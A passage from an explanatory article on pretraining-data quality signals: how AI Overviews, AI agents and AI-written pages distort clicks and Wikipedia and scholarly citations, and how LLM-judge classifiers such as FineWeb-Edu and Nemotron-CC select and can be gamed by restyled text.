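| Overview at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 | −47% |
| Overview lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 | None clear |
| All searches with an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% |
| No overview | 0.63 | 0.66 | None clear |

The last row is a check. The extension changed nothing on those pages, and the two groups behaved alike. The participants came from a paid survey platform, and they used desktop computers, so the effect on phones could differ. Still, this is the best evidence that AI answers themselves reduce clicks.

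In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the loss at 39.8%. They also report that people who clicked stayed on the page for about as long whether or not they had seen an overview. So the remaining clicks don't seem to be better evidence of usefulness than clicks made without an overview.

### Why uneven losses do more harm than fewer clicks

Having fewer clicks would do little damage by itself. If chance is the only source of error, a count of n clicks has a relative error of about 1/√n. When a page's clicks fall from 1,000 to 600, the error grows only from 3.2% to 4.1%. If every page lost the same share, the ranking of popular pages would hardly change.

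The problem arises when AI answers take a larger share of clicks from some pages than from others. Suppose the beekeeper's explanation and a shop's page about hives are equally useful and used to get 1,000 clicks each. AI answers now take 80% of the explanation's clicks and 10% of the shop's.

| Page | Clicks before | Clicks after | Random error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper's explanation | 1,000 | 200 | 7.1% |
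| Shop's page | 1,000 | 900 | 3.3% |

The shop now looks 4.5 times as useful, and more data won't correct this. With ten times as many searchers, the counts would be 2,000 and 9,000, and the smaller random error would make the false ranking look more certain.

The 80% and 10% are invented, but the experiment supports a milder version of the example. On average, a page that people reach only through searches with an overview at the top would lose 47% of its search clicks, while a page reached through other searches would lose almost none. The first page would rank lower unless it was nearly 1.9 times as useful as the second.

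Agarwal and Sen also found that the highest-ranked results lost the most clicks, but those results had the most clicks to begin with. Clicks on the top result fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, and the results just below it seem to have lost a similar proportion. For a corpus builder, the lost clicks therefore distort comparisons between different kinds of question more than comparisons between ranks.

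Pew's data confirm that questions bring up AI overviews more often than short keyword searches do, so explanations tend to lose more clicks. A click model like the one behind ClueWeb22 could treat this loss as a sign of poor quality and score explanations lower in general, including those that nobody ever clicked on.

The share of publishers' page views coming from search also changes differently by region. PPC Land (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, it fell by five percentage points in Southeast Asia, Southern Europe and Latin America but rose from 41% to 48% in Africa. A builder who pools clicks from all regions could mistake such shifts for changes in the pages themselves.

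To correct for the lost clicks, a search company could hide overviews in a small random share of searches, estimate the fraction s of clicks that each page loses to AI answers, and divide the page's remaining clicks by 1 − s. In the example, this gives 200 / 0.2 = 1,000 and 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. The correction would remove the bias, but the explanation's count would still have a random error of at least 7.1%. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the whole search engine, but they could use click data from before May 2024, as in ClueWeb22, or compare clicks only between pages that appeared for the same query, where the losses seem to be more even.

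### Clicks by AI agents

Some clicks now come from AI agents that browse on a user's behalf. Ordinary crawlers are fairly easy to remove from a log because most identify themselves, but an agent that operates a normal browser is much harder to spot. Seer Interactive (2026), a marketing agency, describes agentic browsers that mimic human behaviour as a continuing problem for web analytics. It gives no figure for their share of clicks, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate. Panels like Pew's don't fully solve the problem, because they record activity on a known person's device, where an agent may be using the browser.

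AI agents could make a small share of searches but a large share of clicks. As an invented example, suppose agents make 10 of every 100 searches and open five results each time, while people click once in every two searches. The agents would then make 50 clicks and the people 45. The share of users who have an agent is therefore a poor guide to the share of clicks that are human.

An agent's click has some value because it records that a language model judged a title and snippet relevant. But if one model runs on millions of devices, its clicks repeat the same preferences and shouldn't count as millions of independent opinions. A search company could test how well it separates agents from people by giving known agents and volunteers the same tasks and counting how often its detector misclassifies them. Without such a test, a builder who buys recent click data should ask how the seller removed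 agents' clicks and treat any figure the seller can't support as unknown.

### AI-written pages in the results

People can only click on the results they are shown. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated what happens to those results as AI-written pages multiply, in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They collected ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 competing articles per question by combining several of the original pages and adding keywords likely to rank well. The researchers added these articles one at a time. At each step, two ranking programs, BM25 (a standard formula that matches words) and a language model, chose the top ten results. GPT-5-nano then answered the question from those results.

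| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, language model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

In the last row, BM25's top ten contained on average about 8.1 of the 20 AI articles and 1.9 of the ten originals, so an AI article was roughly twice as likely as an original to appear there. The answers stayed about as accurate throughout, partly because the AI articles were correct more often than the originals (67% compared with 52%), so a builder who checks only accuracy would miss the change. Pages collected from such results would contain more AI text than the web at large, and many would repeat the same few sources. Human-written pages that dropped out of the top ten would get few clicks,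 however good they were, and a filter based on clicks would reject them.

The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because each AI article competed with the pages it had drawn on, and the ranking programs ignored links, clicks and site reputation. Yu, Kim and Kim also tested AI articles with deliberate errors. The language model ranked almost none of these in the top ten, but with BM25 they filled 19% of the top-ten places when they made up 67% of the pool.

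### What AI companies learn from chats

AI companies gain records of conversations as publishers lose visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan expect search and AI platforms to keep a larger share of the data on how people use information. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) warns that if AI answers replace visits altogether, site owners will no longer know how many people saw their content.

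A conversation can contain better evidence than a click. Users may rate an answer, rephrase a question that the chatbot misunderstood, or return a week after moving a beehive to complain that the bees flew back to the old site. That complaint is evidence that the advice failed, which a click on a search result can't provide. Other reactions are harder to interpret. A follow-up question may mean that the answer was interesting or unclear, and people can give a high rating to a pleasant answer that is wrong.

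Feedback on an answer also doesn't show which page deserves the credit. If an answer draws on three pages and the user approves, any of them may have helped, or the model may have known the answer from training. A company could randomly leave a page out of some answers and compare the ratings with and without it. Suppose 70% of users approve of answers that draw on the beekeeper's page and 62% approve of answers that don't. With 1,000 ratings in each group, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so the page almost certainly helps. With only 50 in each, the standard error would be over 9 points, and the difference could easily be chance. Few pages on narrow subjects would get enough ratings, so a company would probably have to train a model on feedback about many pages and predict the rest, as the click model for ClueWeb22 did.

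Only the company that runs the chatbot can do this at scale, and its privacy promises may limit how it uses the records. Outsiders depend on conversations that users agree to share, such as those in WildChat. Olmo 3's classifier takes some of its positive examples from WildChat, but it uses the conversations as samples of good text and doesn't use users' reactions to decide which web pages to keep. No public experiment appears to have tested whether chat feedback can select better pretraining text.

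## Citations: Wikipedia references and scholarly papers

A citation identifies the page it credits, unlike a rating of an AI answer. Corpus builders can use the pages Wikipedia cites as examples of good pages for a quality classifier, as they did for LLaMA. They can also include whole collections of scholarly papers, many of which have passed peer review and been cited in later work.

Wikipedia's policy is that a reader who opens a source should find the claim there, but editors don't manage to enforce this everywhere. According to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026), more than 550,000 English articles had at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025. A reference also covers only one claim, not the rest of the cited page. Wikipedia doesn't publish how-to guides, so its editors seldom need to cite a page like the beekeeper's, however good it is.

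### Whose pages the filters remove

*AboutMe* measured which websites such filters keep and remove. It used 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl snapshots between 2020 and 2023. Each site had a page where the owners described themselves, which the researchers paired with one random page from the same site. From the descriptions, they worked out the site's topic, whether an individual or an organisation ran it and, where possible, the owner's occupation and country. They then scored the random pages with their rebuilt versions of the filters.

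The table shows how often pages on each topic scored in the top or bottom tenth. If topic made no difference, every figure would be about 10%.

| Positive examples for the classifier | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News 28%, clubs 23%, music 23% | Personal blogs 21%, furniture and jewellery 20%, homes 19% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | News 32%, books 20%, software 20% | Property 20%, homes 18%, furniture and jewellery 17% |
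| Wikipedia articles | Research 26%, film 25%, music 21% | Cleaning and repairs 22%, homes 20%, insurance and care 16% |

News sites make up 1.4% of the sample. Their share of the top tenth is 4.0% with the filter trained on Wikipedia's references and 4.5% with the Reddit filter. The Reddit filter puts 18% of blog pages in the top tenth and 16% in the bottom tenth, while the Wikipedia references filter mostly ranks them low.

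The filters' preferences among occupations match their preferences among topics. The Wikipedia references filter puts 32% of correspondents' pages and 30% of historians' in the top tenth, and 25% of quilters' pages and 24% of home inspectors' in the bottom tenth. The Reddit filter puts 43% of game developers' pages in the top tenth. All the quality classifiers tend to give slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. Pages with more of the trade's vocabulary score higher in occupations that a filter already scores highly, but score the same or lower in the lowest-scoring occupations.

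Individuals' pages scored higher on average than organisations' pages with every filter, although the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. Organisations scored lower partly because they run most of the shops and product catalogues, which score badly. Among sites on the same topic, every filter except the Wikipedia references filter was still more likely to remove an organisation's page. That exception fits Wikipedia's reluctance to cite self-published pages.

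These results show whose writing gets filtered out, but not whether a model is worse without it, because the study trained no language models on the filtered text. The losses also depend on the threshold. A page needed a score of 0.383 to reach the top tenth in the study, but RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, kept pages scoring at least 0.25, so its rule would have kept more than a tenth of the study's pages. Even so, a builder who wants practical advice from hobbyists and tradespeople shouldn't use Wikipedia's references as the only positive examples.

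### AI-generated text in Wikipedia articles

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) ran two AI-text detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, with thresholds set to flag at most 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 156 articles (5.36%), and Binoculars flagged 96. The published estimate of 4.36% is GPTZero's rate minus the 1% allowed for false alarms.

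Of the 2,909 new articles, one detector flagged 156 and the other flagged 96. They had 45 flagged articles in common, compared with about five expected by chance if their flags were unrelated (156 × 96 / 2,909). Among the older articles, the two detectors had no false alarms in common. The 45 articles, 1.5% of the total, are therefore very likely to contain AI text, and the true share could be well above that. The flagged articles also had fewer references than other new articles, so they account for a smaller share of the references than of the articles.

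More recent data come from Wiki Education, which trains students and others to edit Wikipedia and brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles written through the organisation's programmes since 2022, none of which predated ChatGPT. Staff spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources. Only 7% had invented sources, but more than two thirds failed verification because a cited source existed and looked relevant but didn't contain the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

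The share of flagged text in the student programme peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). By then the organisation was emailing students whose text Pangram had flagged, which probably helped. But some students may have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much of it Pangram misses. The figure also includes practice drafts, and only 314 of the 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025 concerned live articles.

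New articles are a small part of Wikipedia, so the encyclopedia as a whole changes more slowly. Huang (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, puts the effect of language models on articles at about 1% in certain categories. Some smaller editions contained large amounts of machine-generated text long before chatbots. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that software generated over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that a single user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. A builder would therefore be wrong to treat even a 2021 snapshot of these editions as human writing.

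A failed verification does less harm to a filter like LLaMA's than it may seem. The Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real but off-topic German and French sources. The French source was about a different organism. If it describes that organism well, it is still a reasonable positive example for a classifier that doesn't use the claim. An invented source usually never enters the training set, because there is no page to download. In both cases, the builder loses the evidence that a person read the page and found it useful.

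### References that lead to AI-written sites

A reference to an AI-written page harms this kind of filter more directly, because the page itself becomes a positive example. The French news outlet Next keeps a list of French-language news sites that it judges to be mostly AI-generated. Truong (2026), in *IA et faux médias*, reports that the list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Some of that growth reflects a more thorough search, since users of Next's browser extension have sent in over 5,000 reports. Wikipedia's volunteers checked an earlier list of just over 800 such sites cited on Wikipedia and found no false positives.

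Wikipedia has since found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the listed sites, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). That is 11% of the sites and about 14 references to each. These references are a lot of work for volunteers but probably a small part of any reference set. They would make up 0.3% of a set of ten million. The total number of references to AI-written pages must be higher, because Next lists only news sites in French. But some of the 30,000 may be older than the AI text, if a content farm bought the address of a defunct newspaper. A builder who downloads such a page today still gets the AI version, so an archived copy from around the date of the citation is safer.

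Editors who use a chatbot to look for sources will probably find many more such pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that 27.8% of the sources cited by Microsoft's Copilot were AI-generated. *RAG Collapse* (2026) puts the share for ChatGPT at 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These are detector results for particular sets of questions, and they don't show how many of these pages are then cited on Wikipedia. But Wiki Education recommends chatbots for finding sources, if people then read the sources. A blocklist of known sites would catch only some AI-generated pages. In the Copilot study, two thirds of the domains with any AI-generated source had just one, and the 25 most cited domains accounted for 2.9% of such sources.

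### Wikipedia's rules and the people who apply them

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors added a rule for the rapid deletion of articles that AI had obviously generated with little human input (The Wikipedian, *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025*). 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* explains that a single administrator can now delete an article that meets the criteria. A high detector score isn't enough to justify deletion, according to 林, because people also write in the style that detectors flag. In March 2026, the editors banned text from chatbots, except for translation and minor copyediting. The ban is meant to protect a "purely human-written corpus", according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

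These rules help builders who use Wikipedia's own prose as a reference set but do little for those who use the pages it cites, because an editor can write a sentence by hand and still cite an AI-written site.

Wikipedia may have fewer editors to check sources in future. New editors are most likely to come from its readers, and AI Overviews cut visits from search by about 5% in the comparison of English and German articles described earlier. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes that measure. Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, argues more broadly in *Wikipedia at 25* that Wikipedia isn't growing along with the internet. But fewer visits don't necessarily mean less editing. The most relevant figures for a corpus builder would be how many references editors add each month, how many they remove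 as unsuitable, and how long a bad reference stays in an article.

### Whether polluted references change the filter

None of these measurements shows that a Wikipedia-based filter has become worse. A polluted reference harms the filter only if it changes which pages the classifier scores highly, which depends on the negative examples as well as the positive ones.

Suppose a page is written in a style that only language models produce, and an ideal classifier can recognise that style. Let a be the share of such pages among the positive examples and w their share among the negative ones. With equal numbers of both, the formula for the classifier's score from the first section becomes

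s = a / (a + w)

The table assumes that 5% of the references are AI-written. It compares fresh negative examples, 24% of which are AI-written, as on the web in August 2026, with old ones, of which only 0.1% are. The last column shows the score of a human-written page that would score 0.50 if neither the references nor the negative examples contained AI text.

| Negative examples | Score of AI-style page | Score of human-written page |
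|---|---|---|
| Web sample from 2026 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Web sample from before ChatGPT | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The polluted references still help to filter out AI text if the negative examples are recent, because the recent web contains even more of it, but with old negative examples the classifier treats AI style as a mark of quality. The effect would be weaker in a real classifier that only counts words, because it would recognise the style less reliably. Still, a builder can easily pair new references with old negative examples, since GPT-3-style rebuilds take their negative examples from a 2019 crawl and it is tempting to update only the references.

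To test this directly, a builder could train two copies of the same classifier, one on references that editors added before ChatGPT's release and one on references added after, then compare which pages each keeps from the same pool. Both copies should use the same negative examples, languages and number of positive examples. The test also needs a control, because news and vocabulary change from year to year even without AI. For this, the builder could train separate classifiers on older references from two periods, such as 2018–2019 and 2020–2021.

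Suppose the two older classifiers agree on 90% of the pages they keep. If the 2020–2021 classifier and the newest one agree on 89%, AI has changed little. If they agree on only 70%, the builder should remove the AI-written pages from the new references and retrain. If agreement then returns to nearly 90%, AI text caused the drop. If it stays at 70%, editors have probably changed what they cite. The builder should run the test with both old and fresh negative examples, because the choice could change the result as much as it does in the table.

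Two published studies cover parts of this test. *AboutMe* kept the classifier fixed and changed the kind of reference, but not its date. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, rebuilt the C4 corpus from crawls of different years and scored the documents with the quality classifier used for Google's PaLM. Newer text scored lower, but the study appeared too early for AI text to explain much of the change. The test needs the control because of ordinary drift like this. Neither study settles whether polluted references have changed which documents a filter keeps, so damage to filters is so far plausible but unproven, even though the pollution itself has been measured.

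### Peer review and citation counts

Open corpora of scholarly papers select papers more by whether they were published than by how often they were cited. peS2o, the collection of open-access papers in Dolma, filters by language, length and simple text properties, with no minimum citation count. *The Pile* took papers from repositories such as arXiv and PubMed Central. Distorted citation counts therefore affect these corpora less than changes in what journals and repositories accept. Peer review was never a precise measure of quality, and Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers' judgements vary widely.

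A builder who uses citation counts has to adjust for age and field. A fixed minimum of 20 citations would remove nearly every recent paper and most work in small fields. Dividing each paper's count by the average for its field and year is fairer. A paper on bee diseases with 12 citations, where the average is 6, scores 2.0, while a machine learning paper with 60, where the average is 80, scores 0.75.

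Language models can distort even these adjusted counts, because they tend to recommend papers that are already well cited. Suppose two papers are equally useful, but one has 100 citations and the other has 10. If 50 new authors ask a chatbot for a source, and it always suggests the first paper and they cite it, the counts become 150 and 10. The first paper now has 15 times as many citations as the second, up from 10 times, although none of the new authors compared the two. This would hardly change the ranking of famous papers, but a good paper that started with few citations would be less likely to reach any citation threshold.

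Invented references can also inflate the citation counts of unrelated papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same team's earlier audit of open-access papers in PubMed Central, which flagged thousands of suspected inventions. These references paired a plausible but nonexistent title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. One article on urinary surgery had 18 such references out of 30. A citation database that matches references by identifier alone would credit up to 18 unrelated papers with a citation from that article, while one that also compares titles would reject those matches.

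It is harder to establish how many of these references came from AI. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) looked for untraceable references in the proceedings of supercomputing conferences and found that they appeared as generative AI spread. The conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it for citations. One paper cited a real source with a link that contained ChatGPT's tracking tag, though its authors had disclosed using AI only for grammar. A Google Scholar search found nearly 17,000 articles with such links. The tag shows that the link came from ChatGPT, and the source itself may be sound, but the case suggests that a builder can't rely on disclosure statements to find human-written papers.

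In some fields, few recent papers may have been written without AI. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. These include papers where a model only polished the English, so removing them all would discard much genuine research.

In October 2026, after a surge in submissions, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The limit restrains people who submit in bulk, but it doesn't stop 100 people from submitting one thin paper each. Being on arXiv never proved that a paper had been peer reviewed, and a builder who includes every paper from 2026 can't assume that they are as good on average as those from 2021.

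Invented references give builders a new way to spot careless papers. A program can look up each reference's identifier and compare the title it finds with the one the paper cites. One mismatch may be a typing error, but 18 mismatches in 30 references are a good reason to drop the paper, whether a person or a model wrote it.

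## Replacing human signals with a language model's judgement of quality

Links, votes, clicks and citations are useful only as long as people keep making them. A builder who doubts that they will can have a large language model rate pages instead. This LLM judge can rate a page that nobody has linked to or voted for, including the beekeeper's page. But its rating is based only on the text, so it can't show whether readers who followed the beekeeper's instructions lost their bees.

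### FineWeb-Edu step by step

Having a large model read billions of pages would cost too much, so builders have it rate a sample and train a small model to imitate the ratings. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the 15-trillion-token corpus FineWeb. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 report by the company that built both, describes the procedure:

1. Write a rubric. The judge starts at 0 and adds a point for each of five criteria that a page meets.
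2. Rate a sample. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rated about 460,000 random pages and wrote a short justification before each total.
3. Train a small classifier on most of the ratings. An embedding model turns a page x into a list of numbers e(x), and the classifier learns a weight for each number, so that score(x) = w · e(x) + b comes as close as possible to the judge's rating.
4. Compare the classifier with the judge on the remaining pages. Its F1 score was 82%. This measure falls if the classifier keeps pages that the judge would have dropped, or drops pages that the judge would have kept.
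5. Score the whole corpus, round the scores to whole numbers and keep every page with 3 or more. This took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 GPUs, removed 92% of the corpus and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

The F1 score treats the judge's ratings as correct, so it can't show whether the judge is good. How good the judge is depends first on its rubric. The table lists the rubric's criteria in shortened form, with a guess at how the beekeeper's page would score.

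| Point | Criterion | Beekeeper's page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts | Yes |
| 2 | Educational matter, though perhaps superficial or badly organised | Yes |
| 3 | Fit for teaching; introduces key concepts from school curricula | Doubtful |
| 4 | Like a textbook chapter for schoolchildren, in a clear and consistent style | No |
| 5 | Outstanding for teaching children; thorough and easy to follow | No |

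The page would probably get 2 points and be discarded, because few schools teach children to move a hive. None of the criteria covers whether the information is true.

The filter improved exam results. Hugging Face's team trained two models of just under 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the FineWeb model scored 33% and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance grew by half, from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score was 46% with FineWeb and 57% with FineWeb-Edu.

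The model trained on FineWeb-Edu became better at predicting scientific papers but worse at predicting informal writing. Its perplexity fell from 12.2 to 10.2 on scientific papers but rose from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit posts, from 99 to 192 on tweets by white Americans, and from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English. This tradeoff may be acceptable for a model meant to explain photosynthesis, but probably not for one meant to read customers' messages.

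### Rubric, judge and threshold

The judge would otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as research abstracts, so the rubric focuses on school-level material. Other builders use different criteria. The judging prompt in *TBDFiltering* (2026) gives 40% of the score to linguistic quality, 40% to knowledge and 20% to safety and reliability. Because language is scored separately, a fluent page keeps those marks however many factual mistakes it contains, and a page of good advice loses some if its English is clumsy.

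*Edu-QuRating* (2026) makes factual accuracy one of its criteria. Its small rating model learned from comparisons between pairs of texts, and a page must score above the median on all three of accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. An eighth of the pages would pass if the three scores were unrelated, and half if they always agreed. But the model still judges accuracy from the text alone, without trying any method the page describes or looking anything up.

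To choose a judge, Hugging Face compared Llama 3 with two Mixtral models and with a jury of all three. Llama 3 alone gave the most reliable ratings. This is a little surprising, since averaging several judges should cancel some of their random errors. It suggests that the Mixtral models added more error than the averaging removed.

A language model that judges text quality well in one language may not do so in another. For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), the researchers chose the model, prompt and prompt language by testing them on 100 texts. They had rated 50 of these by hand. The other 50 were translations from FineWeb-Edu that came with its classifier's scores, so only the hand-rated half tests the model against human judgement.

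The small classifier seems to need less adjustment. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained one on English ratings only, using a multilingual embedding model, and kept the top 10% of pages in English and 20 other languages. A language model trained on those pages did significantly better than one trained on unfiltered text. Training the classifier on ratings in all the other languages as well helped only slightly more.

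The threshold of 3 was a compromise, because stricter thresholds raised scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations and physical tasks. This is consistent with what happened to the beekeeper's page, since a filter for school lessons removes a lot of practical advice. The models in this comparison were trained on only 8 billion tokens from one crawl, so the best threshold for a large training run could be different. Hugging Face also released the pages that scored 2 or more, which total 5.4 trillion tokens.

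### AskLLM and other ways to use the ratings

Filtering by a large model's judgement doesn't necessarily work better than a simpler filter. AskLLM prompts a model, without a rubric, to say whether a text would be useful for training and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. When Li and colleagues tested it for DCLM, filtering with it gave a CORE score of 28.6, compared with 27.5 for no quality filter and 30.2 for DCLM's own classifier. The test used one prompt and one judge, so the result is stronger evidence against AskLLM than against LLM judges in general.

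ByteDance applied this idea to program files for Seed-Coder, a family of code models it released in 2025. A large model rates sample files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, and a smaller model is trained on those ratings to score the rest. These scores are more precise than GitHub stars, which apply to a whole repository. But all four criteria concern how the code is written, not whether it works.

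Builders can also combine several classifiers, as *GneissWeb* does with two, since each misses pages that another would keep. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia combined three in *Nemotron-CC*. They had two other language models rate the pages that Llama 3 had rated for FineWeb-Edu, trained a classifier on each set of ratings, and added DCLM's classifier.

Each classifier sorts all pages into 20 equal groups by score, numbered 0 to 19, and a page receives the highest of its three numbers, so one high score is enough. If the classifiers always agreed, 5% of pages would end up in group 19, and if their scores were unrelated, 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% would. The group holds 12.6% of the tokens. This comparison is rough because it sets a share of tokens against shares of pages, but the three classifiers seem to agree very little about which pages are best.

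Su and colleagues then tested how well each of the 20 groups worked as training data. They continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a third of which came from one group, and repeated this for the other groups. They then merged the groups into five quality levels based on each group's average result on nine tasks. This is a sensible precaution because it measures whether higher-scoring text is better instead of assuming it.

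Nemotron-CC also reports that the usual surface rules removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 3 or higher, so it applies the rules only to pages with lower scores. The beekeeper's list without full stops could stay in the dataset if one of the classifiers gave it a high score.

In the last step, a language model with 12 billion parameters rewrote low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It also turned each high-scoring page into several new texts, such as a summary, a list of facts, and questions with answers. The table compares the resulting datasets using models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens, 73% of which came from the dataset under test.

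| Dataset | Distinct web tokens | Rewritten tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | None | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | 1.1 trillion | None | 42.4 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | None | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 0.6 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

DCLM beat FineWeb-Edu by more than 10 points on MMLU, although DCLM's classifier is simpler and partly depends on Reddit votes. Repetition may explain some of the gap, because FineWeb-Edu has so many near-copies that the model trained on it saw each distinct text three to four times on average. But the version of FineWeb-Edu with a threshold of 2 has as much distinct text as DCLM and did no better, so repetition is unlikely to be the main reason.

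A model trained on the best part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM. Part of the gain may come from practice with the format, because nearly half of this dataset consists of questions and answers written by a language model, some of them multiple-choice like MMLU's. The score on CommonsenseQA, another question-answering test, rose by 11.7 points, while HellaSwag and PIQA rose by less than half a point each. To separate the effect of filtering from that of the model-written text, a builder could train one model on the selected pages alone and another on the same pages plus their rewritten versions.

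### Raising a page's score by restyling it

If these classifiers measured what a page teaches, rewriting the page without adding information would change its score very little. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They instructed Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B to restructure each page as a Wikipedia article without changing the information, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two that Nvidia had trained for Nemotron-CC.

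| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Pages that rose to 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6–7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | Just over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8% of its corpus. Restyling every page would add another 6%, nearly doubling the number that pass, if few pages that pass now would fail after restyling. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined. A marketer who wants a sales page in the training data could have it restyled very cheaply, which is easier than finding somebody to link to it.

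The experiment doesn't show that Wikipedia's style alone caused the rise. Qwen may have removed menus and repetition, which would improve a page rather than just restyle it. The embedding model also reads at most 512 tokens, so a shorter opening would fit more of the page's substance within that limit. And since a language model wrote every restyled page, the classifiers may have been responding to AI prose, whatever its style.

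To check the judge, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had three master's students rate each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's rubric. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of the judge, Llama 3.1 70B. If the same gap applied to pages near the threshold, people would give only a 2 to many that the judge rates 3.

However, the selection of these 100 pages probably enlarged the gap. The researchers took them from the pages that had gained or lost most from restyling, and drew them evenly across the judge's scores. High scores are rare on the web, so an even sample contains unusually many pages that the judge overrated. Suppose people agree with the judge about pages it rates 0, but score pages it rates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 lower by 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7 points respectively. The average gap in an even sample is then 0.77. For ordinary pages, it is only 0.30 if the judge gives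 20% of them a 0, 50% a 1, 20% a 2, 8% a 3 and 2% a 4. A builder should therefore ask for the gap at each score, especially at 3, instead of relying on the average.

### Better exam results without a closer match

Benchmark gains may not settle these doubts, because a filter that improves a model may not be doing what its builders think. Nait Saada and colleagues studied classifiers that learn to tell a reference set from web text, and trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller shares of the top-scoring pages. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC's easier questions generally rose. If the kept pages were also becoming more like the reference set, the models should have become steadily better at predicting the reference texts, but with most reference sets they improved at first and then got worse. With two reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that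 predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

The reason lies in the ratio of p_good to p_web, by which such a classifier ranks pages. In the first section's example, the help page on resetting a password scored only 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 removes all such pages, although they are three times as common in the reference set as explanations like the beekeeper's. The model then never practises on text that makes up much of the reference set. Its average prediction error (loss) on the reference set is, for an ideal model,

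loss = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ kept pages)

where H is the unavoidable uncertainty of the reference texts and KL measures how badly the kept pages represent them. Removing a common kind of reference text makes the second term larger.

In effect, the classifier also filters the reference set, because it favours whatever part of that set is least like the web. To confirm this, Nait Saada and colleagues scored the texts in a reference set of scientific writing and divided them into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, the models became steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth also resembled the benchmark questions most closely. A larger model improved on ARC's easier questions when the researchers trained it further on that tenth, but not when they used the whole set. So the benchmark scores rose because the filter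 selected the kind of text that helps with those questions.

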